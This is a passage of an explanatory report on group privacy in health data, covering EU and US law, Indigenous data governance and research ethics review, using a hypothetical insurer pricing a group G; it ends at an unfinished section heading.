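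More records from G may make each patient in the group safer from membership inference, because she would be less unusual in the dataset. The *Nature* study suggests this but doesn't prove it, since it compared groups of different sizes rather than adding patients to one group. So as a small group grows within a dataset, its members' individual exposure may fall while outsiders learn more about the group.

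Methods for making a model fair or private have side effects too. Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, found that forcing a model to treat groups equally can reduce the privacy of the people this is meant to help. A plausible reason is that the model has to fit each patient more closely to do equally well on a group of a few hundred. They also discuss earlier research in which differential privacy made an unfair model even less fair. These trade-offs may be less severe than they look. Knolle and colleagues cite newer work in which strong protection reduced overall accuracy very little, and Askari and Golnari found that simpler programs or shorter training could make membership inference much less successful with almost no loss of accuracy. Neither result shows that the smallest groups would do equally well, so a hospital should check accuracy for each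 group separately before relying on either.

Being in the data also doesn't guarantee that a group benefits. The cost algorithm's training data included Black patients' records, and adding more would only have made the algorithm predict hospitals' lower spending on these patients more precisely.

Even when inclusion helps, it doesn't help everyone in the group. Suppose that adding several thousand images from G reduces the share of cases that a program misses from 40% to 20%. Of G's 50,000 members, 15,000 have the condition, so doctors could find it in 3,000 more of them. The 35,000 without the condition gain much less and have the most reason to resent the insurer's price. But keeping the images out would probably not lower that price, because the insurer doesn't need them. Joining the dataset therefore looks like the better choice for a group like G, and the price is a reason to restrict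 the insurer.

The balance is different when outsiders can learn something only from the group itself. The Havasupai could have prevented the research on their ancestry if nearly all of them had refused to give blood. A people in that position has more to gain from refusing, but its members have to act together, since researchers published conclusions about the San with only four San participants.

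## What does the law protect when no individual can be identified?

Most laws on health data would let the insurer raise its prices for group G, because they protect only identifiable people. A few recent laws mention groups. One, the EU's regulation on sharing health data, bans this kind of pricing, but the ban doesn't apply until 2029 and covers only data obtained through a new system.

### The identifiability test

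Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data, and Recital 26, part of the law's preamble, explains how to tell whether someone is identifiable. *Algorithms that remember* (Veale, Binns and Edwards, 2018) quotes the test, which covers every means of identification that the data holder or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology, so a purely theoretical risk isn't enough.

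The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) treat data as anonymous if the information doesn't relate to a person, or if that person is neither identified nor identifiable. Identifying someone means distinguishing them from other people in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, even without knowing their name. For example, a street may have many people in black suits and many people walking dogs, but only one person doing both. The guidelines are still a draft, with comments due by 30 October 2026 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026).

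Information can relate to a person through its content, its purpose or its effect. A customer in G could argue that the hospital's table relates to her through its effect. The table describes other people, but the insurer, which knows who she is, charges her more because of the table.

The draft rejects this argument in an example much like the hospital case. A bank's anonymised records show that people with certain features often fail to repay their loans. The bank applies this pattern to an applicant who was never in the records and concludes that she is a high risk. That conclusion is personal data about her, but the records can still be anonymous, because the bank learned only something general from them. One way to check this is to remove a person's record and see whether the same conclusion follows. Differential privacy is based on the same reasoning. Removing any one patient's record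 would still leave the rate in G at 30%, so the figure isn't personal data about any of them.

The result can be different for a small group. Suppose the hospital had treated only five members of G, including Dana, and all five had the condition. Anyone who knew that Dana was one of the five would know her diagnosis. The draft has a similar example, in which every member of a team answers a survey and nobody gives the company culture more than three out of five. Their manager then knows that each of them is critical of it, so the totals relate to each member. Nobody can infer Dana's diagnosis in this way from a rate of 30% among 2,000 patients. EU law therefore protects a group's statistics mainly when the group is small and its members are alike, whereas people typically worry about the profiling of large groups whose members differ.

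The customer does have rights over the insurer's estimate of her own risk. If a computer sets her price without human involvement and the price affects her significantly, she can ask for meaningful information about how it set the price. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 case about credit scores, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data. A customer might learn from this explanation that she pays more because she belongs to G. She could then challenge her own price, but she couldn't make the insurer delete the 30% figure or stop using it for other people.

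### The same data in different hands: EDPS v SRB

In 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, handled the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It later invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. According to the judgment, reproduced by Lexploria, the SRB sent 1,104 of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte, replacing each name with a code that only the SRB could match to the name. Some commenters complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their data.

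The Court of Justice ruled in September 2025. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data in essentially the same way as the GDPR. Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the court's press release, sets out three findings:

- A personal opinion relates to the person who expressed it, so the EDPS didn't need to examine the purpose or effect of each comment.
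- Coded data aren't personal data for everyone in all circumstances. They may be anonymous for a recipient who can't identify the people concerned.
- The SRB's duty to tell people who would receive their data arose when it collected the data, so it applied even if the comments were anonymous for Deloitte.

The Court of Justice of the EU sent the dispute back to the lower court without finally deciding it, according to the official notice of *Case C-413/23 P* (2025).

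Suppose the hospital replaces its patients' names with codes, keeps the list that matches them and gives the coded records to the insurer. After this judgment, the position would be roughly as follows:

| | In the hospital's hands | In the insurer's hands |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' original files | Personal data | The insurer doesn't have them |
| Coded records | Personal data | Anonymous, if the insurer can't realistically identify anyone |
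| The table with the 30% figure | Anonymous | Anonymous |
| One customer's estimated risk | The hospital doesn't have it | Personal data |

The hospital would have to tell its patients, when it collected their data, that an insurer might receive the data. That could prompt some patients to object, but the 48,000 members of G who aren't patients would hear nothing.

*Between Nuance and Caution* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2025) warns against assuming that coded data become anonymous whenever they go to another organisation. They are anonymous only if the recipient can't undo the coding or identify people by comparing the data with other sources, and it seems to be up to whoever claims anonymity to show this. The paper also argues that where people could suffer serious harm, the law should protect them if an organisation can tell one person from another, even if it can't find out who they are. This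 would help customers whom an online shop tracks and charges more without knowing their names, but it wouldn't help G, because the hospital's table doesn't separate any patient from the rest.

### The Italian fine on IQVIA

The Italian data protection authority applied the identifiability test to a health database in September 2026, when it fined the data company IQVIA €7 million. *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (Hennis, 2026) describes the case. IQVIA's Italian branch held records of one million patients of 800 family doctors, going back to 2001, and used them for studies partly commissioned by drug companies. An add-on to the doctors' software extracted the records, and in return the doctors got the software free.

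IQVIA said the data were anonymous because it had replaced each name with a meaningless code. But each patient kept the same code for years, which linked all their diagnoses, prescriptions and tests to one another and to their sex, year of birth and location. The authority decided that someone could pick out individual patients and identify them by reasonable means, whether or not IQVIA meant to. An assessment based on k-anonymity had rated the risk as low, but the authority replied that the method covers only some of the details in a record. The database also contained direct identifiers for 3,370 patients, because doctors had typed them into free-text fields that nobody had checked.

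IQVIA also relied on the SRB judgment, arguing that it had merely received coded data. The authority rejected this because IQVIA had chosen the add-on, paid the software company and owned the database, so it was responsible from the moment of collection. IQVIA has 120 days to comply with the law if it wants to continue, and has reserved the right to appeal.

The fine shows that calling data anonymous doesn't make them so. The hospital's release would probably be judged anonymous under the same examination, because it contains only group membership and one diagnosis for each patient. If IQVIA had anonymised its records properly, data protection law would not have stopped its clients from learning which kinds of patients had which diseases.

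### Is a trained model personal data?

In 2018, Veale and colleagues questioned lawyers' long-held assumption that data protection law mostly didn't apply to models because a model isn't a list of records. They described two kinds of attack, membership inference and *model inversion*. Model inversion recovers some of the training data. For example, researchers had used a model that chose doses of a blood-thinning drug, along with some demographic information about patients, to work out the patients' genetic markers. Veale and colleagues compared such a model to a coded file, and the attacker's other information to the list that matches codes to names. If the two together reveal facts about a patient, the model is arguably personal data.

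The EDPB's 2026 draft takes a similar approach. A model fails its anonymity test if someone can query it with what they already know about a person and get a new fact about them that comes from their own record. Whether a model is anonymous therefore depends on the model. For federated learning, Jacquemin cites legal reviewers who think the updates each hospital sends will often be personal data, but who are much less certain about the finished model.

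If the hospital's model were personal data, Dana might be able to see what it contained about her or have that information deleted. But the model would still predict a risk of about 30% for people in G after the hospital removed everything about her. Veale and colleagues also pointed out that people had no data protection rights over a model after it was finished but before somebody decided to use it, and that systems which affect groups rather than individuals faced few solid restrictions.

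### Has the EU changed the definition of personal data?

*Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR and several other laws. The Commission wanted the GDPR's definition of personal data to make clear that information isn't necessarily personal data for an organisation that can't identify the person, even if another organisation can. The member states' governments agreed on their own position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they want to keep the existing definition and add standards for coded data. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, and on 17 November *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page on the German news site netzpolitik.org, still described the changes to the GDPR as planned.

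The outcome affects patients whose coded records pass from one company to another, but not the hospital's table, which identifies nobody under either definition.

### Complaining as a group

In a 2022 case against Meta, the Court of Justice held that data protection law allows a consumer association to sue on people's behalf without naming them, where national law permits it. The association need only identify the category or group of people affected. Such an association could sue over how the insurer handles its customers' data, but only because each customer has rights that the insurer may have infringed.

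Another possibility is Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. It binds governments rather than companies, so G would have to argue that its government had failed to protect it. The Convention lets a "group of individuals" complain, but the European Court of Human Rights normally treats such a group as several people, each of whom must be a victim, as Bart van der Sloot explains in a chapter of the 2017 volume he edited with Taylor and Floridi. The Court generally doesn't hear complaints on behalf of the public.

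The court has sometimes been more flexible. In *Aksu v. Turkey* (2012), a man of Roma origin complained about a book and two dictionaries that he thought insulted Roma people, though none of them mentioned him. The court accepted that negative stereotypes about a group can affect its members' private lives if they are serious enough, but it found that Turkey had not violated his rights. In a European equivalent of the Havasupai case, a tribe member who had never given blood could use this reasoning to argue that demeaning claims about her people's ancestry affected her own private life. The reasoning fits G less well, since an accurate rate of illness isn't obviously a stereotype.

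In 2024 the court went further and let an association of older Swiss women, the KlimaSeniorinnen, complain under Article 8 that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. It rejected the complaints of four individual women, who had not shown that they were affected severely enough. Members of G are in a somewhat similar position, because each loses a modest sum but together they lose a lot. However, the court based the exception on the special features of climate change, so an association for G would have to persuade the court to extend it.

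### Genetic groups

Relatives share much of their DNA, so genetic information doesn't fit easily into a law that treats information as belonging to one person. In 2004 the committee of European regulators that preceded the EDPB suggested that genetics had created a new legally relevant group of biological relatives, which can include a sperm donor and exclude a spouse. The committee thought that relatives might have some claim to information that one of them had provided.

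In a 2003 case, a young woman in Iceland objected to the transfer of her dead father's medical records to a national health database. Iceland's Supreme Court held that she couldn't object on his behalf, but that she had an interest of her own, because someone might infer facts about her from the hereditary traits in his records.

Dara Hallinan and Paul de Hert, in another chapter of the 2017 volume, consider whether data protection law could cover genetic groups more generally. The GDPR's wording gives the idea some support. If a hospital file shows that a named woman has a hereditary disease, and the hospital knows who her sister is, the file arguably relates to the sister as well. The sister would then have an individual right of her own, and the two women might use their rights in opposite ways if they disagreed.

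The idea works less well as the group gets larger. A hospital can find a patient's sister, but not everyone in the country with the same gene variant. If G consisted of carriers of the variant, the law still wouldn't cover the hospital's anonymous table, because shared DNA doesn't make the patients in it identifiable.

### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space Regulation (Regulation 2025/327) comes much closer to banning what the insurer does. It lets researchers, companies and public bodies apply to use health records for purposes other than treating the patients. Permit holders work with the records in a secure environment and may take out only anonymous results.

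Article 54 forbids them to use the data to take "decisions detrimental to a natural person or a group of natural persons". The ban covers decisions that have legal, social or economic effects, or that affect people in a similarly significant way. The article also forbids using the data to exclude people or groups from insurance or to change their premiums. If the insurer had obtained the hospital's records through this system and used them to charge G more, it would have broken the law without identifying anyone. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

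The general ban still leaves some gaps because it covers decisions based on "their" health data, meaning the data of the people the decision harms. The insurer could argue that the 48,000 members of G who were never in the hospital had no hospital data to misuse. That reading would be odd because it would protect only the few people whose records the insurer used. The separate ban on changing premiums seems to leave less room for this argument.

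Publication is a more serious problem, as it is with any control over access. Users have to publish their results, normally within 18 months. Article 54 restricts what people do with data they obtain under the regulation, but it is doubtful whether it covers an insurer that only reads a published article.

The article mainly limits decisions, so it may not prevent harm from publication alone. For example, researchers who published demeaning findings about a people's ancestry would not have refused anyone a job or an insurance policy. They might breach a separate ban on activities that conflict with ethical rules in national law, depending on the country.

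The regulation entered into force in March 2025, but most of its rules on these secondary uses apply only from 26 March 2029, and data such as genetic records will not have to be available until 2031. Individuals can opt out of this use of their records, but groups have no right to do so.

### The AI Act

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some organisations to assess how an AI system could affect people's fundamental rights before using it. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. They must describe the categories of people and groups the system is likely to affect, the harm it could do them, and what the organisation will do if that harm occurs. They must then report the results to the authority that supervises such systems.

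If the insurer sold health cover and used a trained model to set prices, Article 27 would require it to consider the people affected, including those whose records were never in the training data. But if an employee read the hospital's table and wrote a rule to charge people in G more, there would probably be no AI system to assess. An insurer that does use a model might not notice G if the model relies on postcodes or on a pattern nobody has named. Even if an assessment finds that a price harms a group, Article 27 doesn't ban the price or require a private insurer to tell the group.

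This duty was due to apply in August 2026. The European Parliament announced in June that it had approved measures to simplify the law (*AI Act*, 2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July and, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The new date for insurance pricing is 2 December 2027. This amendment was separate from the proposal to change the GDPR.

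EU law can also forbid a group price directly. Since December 2012, it has barred insurers from charging men and women different premiums, even when accurate statistics show that their risks differ. The rule is about equal treatment, so it applies however the insurer learned the statistics. It would protect G only if G's members were all of one sex.

### The United States

The main American health privacy law, HIPAA, covers hospitals, other health care providers and health insurers. It stops restricting patient data once the hospital has de-identified them. Rijo describes two ways to do this. Under one, the "safe harbour", the hospital removes 18 kinds of detail, including names, email addresses and full-face photographs. It must reduce dates to the year and combine all ages of 90 and over. It may keep the first three digits of a postcode if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover.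 It must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify someone. For instance, a rural clinic with the only local case of a rare disease might fail this condition even after removing everything on the list.

Alternatively, a statistical expert can certify that the risk of identification is very small. This costs more but lets the hospital keep more useful detail.

Membership of an ethnic or religious group isn't on the list of 18 identifiers, so the hospital could release its data under the safe harbour with the column for G included. HIPAA wouldn't stop the insurer from counting the cases. If the hospital did delete the column, the rule on postcodes would give G some accidental protection, because the insurer would see a large area instead of the one postcode where most members of G live, and the higher rate of illness there would be harder to notice.

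California's consumer privacy law adds conditions for businesses that hold de-identified data. They must publicly promise not to re-identify anyone and bind whoever receives the data to the same conditions. The data must also not reasonably allow anyone to infer information about a particular consumer. These conditions could restrict how companies share data, but they still concern the individual consumer.

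The US Justice Department took a different approach in a national security rule that mostly came into force in April 2025. The rule bans or restricts deals that give China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or people and companies linked to them, access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive data, even if the data are anonymised, de-identified or encrypted. It covers health data on more than 10,000 people in a 12-month period, and human genomes from more than 100 people.

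The hospital's 10,000 records would fall just short of the rule's threshold. An American hospital with 10,001 patients could not simply sell its de-identified records to a Chinese insurer, but it could still sell them to an American one with no such links. The rule therefore gives G very little protection. It matters for group privacy as a precedent, because it restricts the transfer of data whether or not the recipient could identify anyone.

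### What Canadian regulators think

*Perspectives of Canadian privacy regulators on anonymization practices and anonymized information* (El Emam, Fineberg and colleagues, 2024) reports regulators' detailed views on whether anonymous data should be free of oversight. It draws on interviews in early 2022 with 16 people from 13 of Canada's 14 federal, provincial and territorial privacy offices.

The regulators mostly thought that organisations shouldn't need consent to anonymise people's data, provided they did it properly and were open about it. They generally supported a ban on attempts to re-identify anyone. Some also wanted to limit how organisations used anonymised data, for instance to "socially beneficial" purposes, though they recognised that it would be unclear what the phrase covered. A minority thought regulators should stop intervening once there was no serious possibility of identifying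 anyone.

A requirement that data uses be "socially beneficial" would probably let a clinic use the hospital's data to decide where to offer tests. But the insurer could argue that accurate pricing benefits the customers outside G, so a regulator would have to judge whose benefit counts. El Emam and colleagues worry that this uncertainty could discourage organisations from anonymising data. They also note that a hospital which publishes data openly can't guarantee how others will use them.

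All the regulators recognised what the study calls a "moral gap". University researchers who use anonymised data usually need approval from an ethics board, but a company that uses the same data for marketing may not, and its conclusions can harm a group even if nobody can identify the members. The regulators liked the idea of ethics reviews for such projects, but only a few wanted to make them compulsory. One worried about "ethics-washing", in which a company uses a review to make a harmful project look respectable.

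They were less sure what to do about trained models. They agreed that a model should count as personal information if someone could realistically recover people's records from it. They also saw that models could harm groups in other ways, but one asked whether the law should target the model or the harmful decisions companies and governments make with it. In G's case, a rule about decisions would apply to the insurer's price even if the insurer had never used a model.

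## Who could decide on behalf of a group, and by what means?

If a rule forbids harmful decisions, somebody still has to judge which decisions are harmful. A tribe with its own government can judge this for itself. Group G in the hospital example has no government or spokesperson, so either somebody else would have to speak for it, or lawmakers would have to find a rule that works without a representative.

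### Tribal research review

American Indian tribes can pass research codes, which are tribal laws about what researchers must do to study the tribe's members. Under its code, a tribe can approve a study, refuse it or attach conditions, such as requiring a new application for every later use of the data. The Navajo Nation has had its own review board since the 1990s, and researchers need the board's permission to start a study and again to publish it. In 2002, the Nation also declared a moratorium on genetic research.

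A code like this could have helped the Havasupai. The researchers would have had to ask the tribe before using the blood for anything except diabetes research, and the tribe could have objected to the papers on migration and inbreeding before publication.

*Using Indigenous Standards to Implement the CARE Principles* recommends such codes over giving Indigenous people seats on existing committees. It argues that Indigenous nations should own their data, govern how others store it and set the terms for its reuse.

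The main weakness is that a tribe's authority stops at its borders. Suppose a tribe has 5,000 members, 3,000 of whom live in a distant city. A hospital there could recruit 200 of them, with each person's consent, and publish a rate of illness for "the tribe". The tribe's board would have little power over the hospital unless the hospital had agreed to follow the code. *Using Indigenous Standards* therefore also calls for other institutions to adopt policies that protect people who live off tribal land or who identify as Indigenous without belonging to a tribe.

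### OCAP and CARE

First Nations in Canada use four principles known as OCAP, a trademark of their own data organisation, the First Nations Information Governance Centre:

- *Ownership*: a community collectively owns the information about it, much as a person owns information about herself.
- *Control*: the community has a say at every stage, from the choice of question to publication.
- *Access*: the community can get data about itself, whoever holds them.
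- *Possession*: the community keeps the data itself or chooses who keeps them.

Under OCAP, control lets a community refuse a study, and access lets it demand data that others are withholding. The tribes in South Dakota that waited months for syphilis data needed access. OCAP isn't a statute, so it mostly binds researchers through contracts and funders' rules.

The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, apply worldwide. *Genetic research with Indigenous Peoples* describes them as minimum guidance that always refers researchers back to each people's own rules. They complement the FAIR principles, under which scientists should make data findable, accessible, interoperable (usable with other data) and reusable. The two sets can conflict. For example, a public file of genomes labelled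 by tribe might be FAIR but would violate CARE if the tribe had never agreed to its reuse. *Operationalizing the CARE and FAIR Principles for Indigenous data futures* (Carroll, Herczog and colleagues, 2021) argues that data systems should apply both sets together.

"Collective benefit" also covers which questions researchers ask. In 2012 a team studied the genetic origins of Native Hawaiians using samples from a study set up mainly to investigate cancer. According to CHIRON's *Cases of Group Harm in Biorepository Research* (2026), a discussion kit for researchers, Native Hawaiian scholars say their communities don't consider research on their origins a priority and would rather see work on heart disease and diabetes.

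Much less is known about how well any of this works. *A systematic review of responsible stewardship of research and health data* found 41 relevant publications on Indigenous communities from 2013 to 2024. Twenty were original research, and most of the others were essays, reviews or policy briefs. In a current project in Alaska, tribal health organisations and universities are building machine learning models of when remote villages need air ambulances. *Community-engaged artificial intelligence* reports that the team tailors the models to communities' needs and local health workers' concerns, and that early successes led to a second grant, partly for work on governance and ethics. This is encouraging, but a second grant doesn't show that the first project prevented harm.

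### The San Code of Research Ethics

San leaders in South Africa published their code in 2017, after the dispute over the San genomes. It requires researchers to show respect, honesty, justice and fairness, and care, and to follow a process managed by the South African San Council. The process covers a study from the first idea through approval to publication.

Under the code, researchers must approach the community before they begin and can't assume it will agree. They must explain possible harms in plain language, keep their promises to report back, and offer something in return, such as training or paid work as translators. The San can refuse a project and may blacklist researchers who break the code.

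But the code has no legal force of its own. A university can require its staff to follow it, and an ethics board or journal can ask whether they did. A researcher who downloads San genomes that are already public doesn't need the council's approval. The council has done better where the law supported it. In 2019, under South African rules on traditional knowledge, it and a Khoikhoi council won a levy of 1.5% on the farm price of rooibos, a plant that both peoples used long before anyone sold it as tea.

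The council also can't speak for every San person, as the dispute over the genomes had already made clear.

### Members, dissenters and leaders

Even a recognised government has to decide who its members are. A tribe may require a certain ancestry or descent from someone on an old list. A person who grew up in the community may therefore have no vote on research that describes her, while a distant descendant has one.

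Members may also disagree. Group approval is usually required in addition to individual consent, so members of a tribe that approves a study can still decline to give blood. A refusal is harder on dissenters because it can keep them from taking part. Suppose 60% of a tribe's members oppose genetic research and 40% want it, including a family with a rare inherited disease. A ban protects the majority from findings they don't want, but it may prevent the family from getting a diagnosis. The tribe could reduce this harm by making exceptions for medical need, or by letting the family join a study elsewhere that doesn't name the tribe.

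Leaders also have their own interests. A council might approve a study because the university has offered to pay for a new office, or reject one because it could show that the council's clinic performs badly. That is a reason for open meetings and appeals, but not necessarily for handing the decision to outside experts, who may have conflicts of interest too. *Institutional review board challenges related to community-based participatory research on human exposure* cites a survey of 893 members of ethics boards at American universities and similar institutions, which found that 36% had had at least one relationship with industry in the previous year.

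The smokers' veto is less of a problem here than it was for a general right against inferences, because if a tribe refuses a study of diabetes, researchers can usually study diabetes in other people. A power to block publication is more troubling, because it could hide a finding that outsiders or the tribe's own members need, such as evidence that a river is polluted. Once a study has results, a right to read the paper first and publish a reply alongside it seems safer than a veto, although a reply would not have undone much of the harm the Havasupai described.

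### What an American ethics board may weigh

For most groups, the closest thing to a representative is the committee that reviews research. In the United States, these committees are called institutional review boards (IRBs) and work under the Common Rule, a set of regulations for federally funded or conducted research on people.

The rule requires a board to check that "risks to subjects" are reasonable compared with the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the research may produce. According to the text on eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, boards should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy.

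This creates an imbalance between the benefits and the risks a board can count. Suppose a university recruits 200 volunteers from G to measure how common the condition is. The board can count the value of the knowledge to everyone, including doctors who will use it for decades, but not the higher price insurers may charge because of it. The other 49,800 members of G aren't subjects, so the board doesn't count risks to them either.

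In *Consideration and Disclosure of Group Risks in Genomics and Other Data-Centric Research* (2025), Chapman, Quinn, Natri and others ask whether to change the rule in three places. Boards would consider possible harm to groups when they weigh risks and benefits. Researchers would tell participants about such harm when asking for consent. Regulators would reconsider when boards may waive consent. One of the current conditions for a waiver is that the study poses no more than minimal risk to the subjects. A study of 10,000 old hospital records could easily meet that condition because the risk to each patient is tiny, even if the result is bad for everyone in G.

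The *American Journal of Bioethics* published the article with 15 commentaries and an editorial. Some replies defended the existing rule, as Rhodes and Blanchard did in *Research and Reasons* (2025). One good reason to keep the clause is that it stops boards from blocking research whose political consequences they dislike. If a study might show that a popular welfare programme doesn't work, a board member who supports the programme shouldn't be able to block the study by calling that result a harm to the poor. This objection applies more strongly to letting boards refuse studies because of such harms than to making researchers disclose the risk.

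Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025) raise a different problem with disclosure in their editorial *Looking Beyond the IRB*. A volunteer who is told about a risk to her group can't avoid it by staying out, as long as others take part. The warning might still matter to her because she doesn't want to contribute to a study that could hurt her relatives. But it would leave her to judge whether the study is acceptable, which Waeiss and colleagues think is the researcher's job. They also doubt that overworked boards can foresee distant consequences, or that researchers can easily say which groups are at risk, since analysis can create new groups.

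Waeiss and colleagues prefer to make researchers think about harm earlier. At Stanford University, academics in the Ethics & Society Review coach colleagues who apply for certain grants, and applicants receive the money only after they say how they will reduce possible harms. The European Research Council does something similar, and in ethically complex projects the researchers' promises become part of the grant contract. Waeiss and colleagues admit that reviewing thousands of proposals this way would take a lot of work and might become another checklist.

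A case from New Zealand supports their emphasis on researchers. In 2006 a team told a conference that a gene variant nicknamed the "warrior gene" was more common in their Māori sample, and told the press that the Māori had historically been "fearless warriors". According to CHIRON, the researchers later retreated from these statements, but only after they had caused harm. An ethics board that had approved the collection of samples years earlier could hardly have foreseen what the team would tell the press.

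In *Beyond Individual Responsibility*, Eitenberger and colleagues (2025) criticise the proposal on other grounds. They say it extends protections built for individuals to selected communities, and they call for structural solutions based on justice. Watson, Cadigan and Ellis respond to Chapman and colleagues' example of a 2019 genetic study of same-sex sexual behaviour. They observe that the harms, such as discrimination and criminalisation, mostly happen outside research and after it. If they are right, most of the harm would happen outside the research that even a perfect ethics board reviews. In *Wanted, but Elusive* (2025), a reply to the commentaries, Chapman explained that the main goal had been to start a discussion about what, if anything, to do.

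According to Waeiss and colleagues, the United States is the only country that forbids its ethics committees to consider the downstream effects of research. In Australia, one genomics expert interviewed for *Empowering human research ethics committees to review genomics applications* thought researchers should include a plan for group harms in their ethics applications.

None of these changes would have applied to the insurer. Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) confirms that studies of existing data fall outside the rule if researchers can't readily work out who the subjects are. *Big Data, Biomedical Research, and Ethics Review* reports calls for boards to review such studies anyway and to protect group privacy. Even then, boards wouldn't have reviewed the insurer's work, because it was setting prices,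 not doing federally funded research.

### An American network that tried

The eMERGE network links genetic data to medical records at ten American sites. It shows what researchers can do for groups under the present rules and what those researchers cannot control. *Navigating data sharing in research* (Lewis, Clayton and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's fourth phase.

Anyone who wants to use the network's data fills in a form with a box to tick if the work could be sensitive or stigmatising. If they tick it, the proposal goes to the steering committee, which may consult outside experts and community members. Each site can also keep its own patients' data out of a particular study. The box is the weak point, because researchers who don't realise that their work might stigmatise anyone won't tick it.

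The network also made a decision for groups that had no representative. After the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022 and several states banned gender-affirming care, the sites agreed not to extract codes for elective abortion, gender transition or suspected child abuse from patients' records. They kept codes for mental illness and drug use. They also kept codes for hormone-related conditions because they needed them for research on breast and prostate cancer.

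This protected people by removing data that could support legal action against them, but it also prevents anyone from using the dataset to study topics such as health after an abortion. The network had not asked patients which codes to leave out. Lewis and colleagues want future studies to plan data sharing with the communities concerned. In interviews, transgender and gender-diverse participants expressed fears about sharing data on gender identity, which suggests the network guessed correctly for at least some of them.

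The funder requires the data to go into a federal repository, where most of these protections no longer apply. A federal committee then decides who may use the data, mainly by checking whether a request fits the original consent. Its members must all be federal employees, so nobody from an affected community can join unless they work for the government. The committee has some power over users, who sign a binding agreement and must report what they did, and the public can see their requests. But Lewis and colleagues mention allegations that people improperly obtained data from a study of American children and misused them for research on race.

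### Collective impact assessment

In the volume edited by Taylor and colleagues, Mantelero proposes letting others represent people who can't organise. Before an organisation uses data on a large scale, somebody would assess the social and ethical effects as well as the risks to individuals' privacy. Consumer groups, trade unions and similar bodies would take part, and a data protection authority would supervise the process and balance the competing interests.

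The GDPR already requires an impact assessment for high-risk uses of personal data. Jacquemin values these assessments as a structured way to find remaining risks and decide who is responsible for them. Mantelero's version would be broader and more independent. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the insurer would assess its own system and could keep the price regardless of what it found.

In G's case, a consumer group could argue that the price is unfair, and the insurer could reply that dropping it would cost its other customers €40 each. An authority with the power to forbid the price would then have to decide whether it is fair, and would do so openly, which is an improvement on leaving the decision to the insurer's pricing department.

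But someone first has to notice G. An assessor could search for groups that pay more, including groups with no name, but would get many false alarms. If the assessor tested 1,000 groupings unrelated to price, about 50 would still look significant at the usual 5% threshold.

### The right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed in 2019 that companies should have to justify "high-risk" inferences before using them. These are inferences that invade privacy or could damage someone's reputation, are hard to verify, and feed into important decisions. The company would have to explain:

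1. why it is acceptable to draw the inference from this kind of data;
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for this decision;
3. whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

A person could then challenge an inference she thought was unreasonable. She would not need an association or the agreement of other members, and a successful challenge might lead the insurer to change its rule for everyone.

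The insurer would have trouble with the third point, because hospital patients tend to be sicker than its customers. Suppose the rate among its customers in G were 18% instead of 30%. If each case costs €1,000 a year, the fair charge on the insurer's own logic would fall from €300 to €180. But G would still pay more than other people if the rate among other people was lower, and better data would make the price easier to defend. Only the first two points could remove the charge entirely, and applying them requires somebody to settle the original dispute about which inferences are acceptable.

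### Limits on what a model is for

Data protection law already requires organisations to say why they are collecting personal data and mostly stick to that purpose. Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier want to apply the same rule to trained models, even if the training data were anonymous. A hospital could train a model to help diagnose depression, but nobody could later use it to screen job applicants or price insurance.

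This remedy doesn't depend on knowing which groups the model has found, so it would protect people in an unnamed cluster as well as members of a tribe. It also lets the clinic use a model that the insurer can't. But regulators would have to track copies of the model, and a company could state its purpose so vaguely that it ruled out no use.

The insurer in the original example needed only a table, so the purpose limit on models wouldn't apply unless the law treated a table as a kind of model. Extending the limit to tables would restrict what readers may do with ordinary published statistics.

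### Data solidarity

The political scientist Barbara Prainsack and colleagues propose an approach called *data solidarity*, which starts from what a use of data does for the public rather than who owns the data or whether they identify anyone. *Consumer health technology data in the German healthcare system* summarises the approach in three parts: support beneficial uses, reduce harm, and return some of the profits to the public. Low-risk uses with social value deserve active support. Governments should restrict or ban high-risk uses of little value. For mixed cases, they might tax commercial use or share control of the platform.

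A clinic's use of the 30% figure to offer tests clearly counts as beneficial. The insurer's pricing costs its customers in G €320,000 a year and saves its other customers the same amount, so its customers as a whole gain nothing. Someone applying data solidarity could reasonably classify that as a risky use with little public value and forbid it. The insurer would answer that accurate prices stop healthy customers from leaving, so the result still depends on who classifies the use.

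Prainsack and others have also proposed funds for people harmed by data use who can't show that anyone broke the law. Such a fund could help a customer who can't prove which of three datasets raised her price. But she would still have to know that she had paid more because of G.

In an interview with ICT&Health, *'My data' over 'our data.' Why do we need data solidarity?* (2025), Prainsack argues that the European Health Data Space missed the chance to treat some data as a public good and lets technology companies keep profiting from health data with little return to the public. But its ban on using the data to raise people's insurance premiums fits the part of data solidarity that deals with harm.

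### India's proposal for community rights

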